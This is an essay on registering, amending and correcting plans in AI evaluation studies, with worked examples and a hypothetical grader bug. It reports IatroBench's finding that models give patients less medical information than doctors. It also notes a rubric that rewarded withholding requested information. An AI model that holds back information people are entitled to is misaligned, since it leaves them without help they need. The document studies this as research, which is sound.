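| Data seen | 200 pilot replies without model names; no totals |
| Results affected | Every accuracy score, none of which exists yet |
| New hash | Hash of version 2 of the manifest, registered on 3 March |

The entry on data seen matters most and is the hardest to verify. It should cover more than scores. Xu and Chen wanted to know whether certain settings raised accuracy mainly by making more replies readable. Their pilot showed how many replies were unreadable, which hinted at the answer, and they twice changed which comparisons were primary after seeing those numbers. This was allowed because they had not yet frozen the plan, but saying only that they had seen no accuracy scores would have left out important information. They disclosed that they had seen the pilot numbers,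 and their records list what they had seen before each change.

A correction also needs to record how the error affected the results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) propose eight fields for every bug, including how the team found it, a test that fails on the old code, the wrong number that readers would have seen, and how much that number changed. They argue that nobody can audit the entry without the last two.

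### How did studies from 2026 record their changes?

Before they began, Xu and Chen decided to allow a change only if it left the requests, parsing, scoring and order of calls untouched. Each change also needed a written note and a trial run that reproduced the recorded hashes of the prompts. Any other change required a new registration. Readers can use the hashes to check that the prompts stayed the same.

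They admit two exceptions in their first study. They waived a stopping rule once, and they settled an ambiguous rule after seeing the outputs. The second decision changed one result from "inconclusive" to "fails", so they report the totals under both readings of the rule.

A change can meet Xu and Chen's four conditions and still affect the results. In their third study, a program searched for better prompts, and a safety check stopped it whenever a request appeared to contain the right answer. The check halted the first search because a candidate prompt included the harmless line "Answer: Yes/No". Xu and Chen narrowed the check and let the search continue. No request or score changed, but the frozen program would have stopped there, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which prompt it would have selected. They made the change before sending any test question, so they could not have chosen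 it for its effect on the test scores.

Chen and colleagues instead prohibited any change to criteria, thresholds or scoring once data existed. They allowed other repairs only if they could show that the existing data were unaffected. After the scheduling crash, they confirmed that the held-out cases in all 37 saved pairs had workable schedules. They published the check and its inputs so that readers can run it themselves, which provides much better evidence than just stating that the bug did no harm.

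Their records contain less about how they chose new values. Any budget above 60 would have made the payment experiment possible, and they chose 100 by judgement. They had no results to guide the choice, but a tighter budget might have made the task harder. A plan could avoid relying on judgement by including a rule for choosing replacement values.

Li, Fan and Zhuang labelled changes to their registered plan instead of banning them. They were testing whether scores on five safety benchmarks respond more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording. After registering the plan, they found two scoring faults. One benchmark's loader always put the correct answers first, which favoured models that tend to pick the first option. On another benchmark, the scorer looked for two words among the 50 most likely next tokens, usually found neither, and fell back on the most common label. They had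 introduced the second fault while fixing an earlier one.

The researchers labelled every analysis after these discoveries as exploratory. This was the right decision, because the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark once they repaired the pipeline. Readers can tell from the label that the researchers had already seen results when they settled on the final method, but not whether that method is correct.

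The same team had planned to have people check whether their measure tracked what the benchmarks are supposed to test. They dropped that check, so a fallback in the plan required them to rename the "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" the "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdraw the stronger claim.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, labels individual numbers. The study tests a model that audits other models' code, data and reports. Dong recorded planned departures as numbered amendments, named two unregistered analyses, and marked all other unregistered figures "post hoc". The auditor flagged 23 of 25 reports with fabricated but consistent results, and in a post hoc reading, 21 of those flags identified the actual fault. A reader can treat the first number as the outcome of a planned test and be more careful with the second.

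Dong also shows how to act on a disappointing result without hiding it. In the first registered test on scientific code, the auditor flagged 88 per cent of defective programs but also 69 per cent of correct ones, partly because it judged each step by whether it solved the whole problem. Dong then registered a second test with a clearer task description, and the auditor flagged 73 per cent of defective programs and 36 per cent of correct ones. The report includes both tests, so readers can see that the new description reduced false alarms but also led the auditor to miss more defects.

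### A registered check that nobody ran

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, sets the registered plan beside what happened. IatroBench uses 60 medical scenarios to test whether models give patients less information than they give doctors. Its main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much important information each reply omitted, from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Flash, the second grader, used a simpler rubric. The study departed from its plan in several ways:

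| Registered plan | What Gringras did | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out pilot data | Used 540 pilot scores among the 785 from the main grader | How many scores came from the pilot |
| Exclude empty replies and average by scenario | Gave empty replies the worst score and analysed replies one by one | All six models show significant omissions; as registered, five do |
| Compare the main grader with physicians | Compared the second grader with physicians | The main grader's scores for 7 of the 100 replies |
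| Use no system prompt | Added "You are a helpful AI assistant." | The added sentence, but not its effect |

The missing physician check is the most serious departure. It could have changed the instrument, because the plan required Gringras to revise the main grader's prompt if the grader's agreement with physicians fell below a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the seven replies that can be compared, the main grader's average score was 1.43, while the two physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven replies are too few to estimate the disagreement, but this gap is a good reason to distrust the size of the main results. Without the disclosure, a reader could have assumed that the physicians had approved both graders.

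Gringras also reports that earlier versions of the paper had paired some scores with the wrong replies. Agreement between the two graders was 0.045 in one version, 0.066 in the next and 0.014 in the corrected one. All three are close to zero, so the conclusion is the same. However, only the omission scores are still available for 245 replies, so readers can recompute the results on omission but not some of those on harmful advice.

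A team can also replace an instrument for practical reasons. In *Frontier Lag*, a study of whether academic papers test outdated models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) had registered GPT-5.4 mini to extract information from the papers, but switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7 per cent as much per token and offered better coverage. They compared the replacement with other models and found reasonable agreement with Claude Opus on the main subjective questions. Cost is unrelated to the findings, but the DeepSeek model is still a new instrument, and its agreement with Opus doesn't show what GPT-5.4 mini would have extracted.

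The same study shows why it can be useful to keep an awkward rule and report the alternative. One measure compared each tested model with a better one from the same family, released within 90 days of it. GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 were exactly 90 days apart in the study's data, but 91 days apart by OpenAI's date for GPT-4. Using OpenAI's date lowers the median gap from 12.63 to 8.54 points on a scale of model capability. Gringras and Salahshoor kept the registered result and disclosed the other.

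### Should graders read outputs before they fix the rubric?

The strongest case against freezing early comes from studies of how people grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop criteria for judging a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had read. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. If people learn what they want by reading answers, a rubric written beforehand will probably leave out something important.

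IatroBench's simpler rubric illustrates the danger, because it capped a reply's omission score at 1 if the reply offered the user at least one practical way forward. A model could therefore withhold the information a patient requested, refer them to an emergency department, and still get a good score. When the main grader scored a reply 1 or higher, the second grader scored it 0 in 87 per cent of cases. Two physicians who used the same rubric mostly agreed with the second grader, so a better grader would not have solved the problem.

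But if graders change their criteria during the main study, their scores no longer measure the same thing throughout. Suppose they grade 100 answers from model A and then 100 equally good answers from model B, becoming stricter as they go. They pass 70 of A's answers and 65 of B's, so A appears to be 5 percentage points better. Mixing the two models' answers would spread the change over both models but would not make early and late grades comparable, so the team should also have the graders regrade some early answers at the end, without seeing their first grades.

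A team can use outputs to improve a rubric and still freeze it before the main scoring, if the two steps use separate data. Graders read pilot answers, discuss disagreements and revise the rubric until it stops changing. The team then freezes it and scores answers that nobody has read. The team leaves the pilot scores out of the main results because it shaped the rubric around the pilot answers.

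The pilot has to be large enough to include unusual answers. If a certain kind of reply makes up 2 per cent of outputs, the chance that a random pilot of n replies contains at least one is

1 − 0.98^n

This is 64 per cent for 50 replies, 87 per cent for 100 and 98 per cent for 200. The pilot should also include several models, because a rubric developed on one model's short answers may not suit another's long ones.

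The plan won't cover every kind of reply, so it can let graders mark a reply as unclear and have someone who doesn't know which model wrote it decide how to score all replies of that kind. If the decision adds a rule to the rubric, the graders apply the rule to every reply, including those they have already graded.

### When is it better to depart from the plan?

Following a plan exactly can produce a worse test. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) distinguishes the validity of a test from its severity. A test is valid if its result supports the conclusion researchers draw from it, and severe if it would probably have contradicted that conclusion had the conclusion been false. A deviation can raise validity, for example when the data clearly violate an assumption of the registered statistical test. But it lowers severity if the researchers could have chosen it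 because they liked the result.

If a plan counts any answer outside a fixed format as wrong, and a new model gives correct answers in another format, the registered score measures compliance with the format more than knowledge. Accepting the other format makes the test more valid. The test loses little severity if someone who has seen no scores writes the new rule and applies it to every model. If the team looks for unusual formats only in its favourite model's answers, it raises that model's score and makes the comparison unfair.

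The change to how IatroBench scored empty replies was less clearly justified. Giving an empty reply the worst score is defensible, because it leaves out everything the user needs. But nearly all the empty replies had reached the output length limit, so they may reflect the test's settings more than the models' willingness to help. It was therefore essential to report the registered analysis as well, since one model passed only under the revised rules.

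### A grader bug in the middle of a study

A laboratory plans to compare four models on 2,000 questions. So far it has scored models A and B, and A leads 61 per cent to 58. A researcher then notices that the grading program sends the grader only the first 4,000 characters of each reply, which cuts off the final answer in longer replies. Under the plan, the grader reads the whole reply.

The laboratory should first save the original scores with the hash of the version that produced them. Someone who doesn't know the scores then fixes the program and writes a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The team registers the new version before scoring models C and D, so the change is an amendment for those two models and a correction for A and B.

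The researcher may have found the bug only because B's score looked too low. The team should therefore look for further bugs in a random sample of replies from every model, including replies that the grader accepted. It should set the sample size in advance, because otherwise it may stop looking as soon as the results seem right.

Next, the laboratory re-scores every stored reply, not only the long ones. The fix can't affect replies under 4,000 characters, so any change in their scores comes from the grader's random variation or from a new bug. If unusually many of them change, the repair has probably broken something, as happened to Li, Fan and Zhuang. The laboratory also runs the old version on C and D, which completes the comparison:

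| Model | Original grader | Corrected grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 62% |
| B | 58% | 66% |
| C | 70% | 72% |
| D | 49% | 53% |

C is best and D is worst under both versions, so the fix changes the ranking only by reversing A and B. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 1.5 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to miss the same questions. Chance is unlikely to explain A's original lead of 3 points, and even less likely to explain B's new lead of 4. Because the old program clearly violated the plan, the laboratory should use the corrected scores as its main result and state that B beats A only after the correction. If a decision depends on which of the two is better, the laboratory can test both on new questions with the corrected grader.

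Chen and colleagues' rules would have barred the laboratory from changing the scoring after collecting data. They argue that no check can show wrongly computed measurements to be sound. That is a good reason for a ban if the laboratory has kept only the scores. If it has also kept the replies, it can measure and correct the error, and a ban would leave B's score 8 points too low.

### Can amendments empty a plan?

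A plan with enough exceptions no longer constrains the researchers. Zhang and Yang's study of changing judges had 17 amendments, and the third of Xu and Chen's studies had 13 additions to its plan, so a critic could reasonably question whether freezing the original plans served any purpose.

Choosing amendments after seeing results raises the risk of a false success, as repeated checks for grader drift do. Four changes with two defensible options each give 16 possible analyses. If each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 56 per cent if the analyses are independent, and lower if they are related.

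If the researchers make the same four changes before seeing any relevant data, they run only one analysis, and its false-success rate stays at 5 per cent. The number of amendments is therefore a poor guide to how much value a plan has lost, because one change to the main measure made after seeing the data does more damage than seventeen changes to file handling made before seeing it.

Where possible, researchers should also run the original plan and report both results side by side. If they support the same conclusion, the amendments did not create it. The original plan cannot be run when a provider has withdrawn the grader or the original task had no solution, as in the payment experiment. Readers then have to rely on the reasons and dates in the record.

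Many amendments in the first days usually mean that the pilot was too small. A plan can set a limit, for example that any change to the main measure after the first results turns the study into a pilot. The team would then register the revised plan and run it on new questions. This rule would be too harsh for most drug trials, but AI evaluations are usually much easier to repeat.
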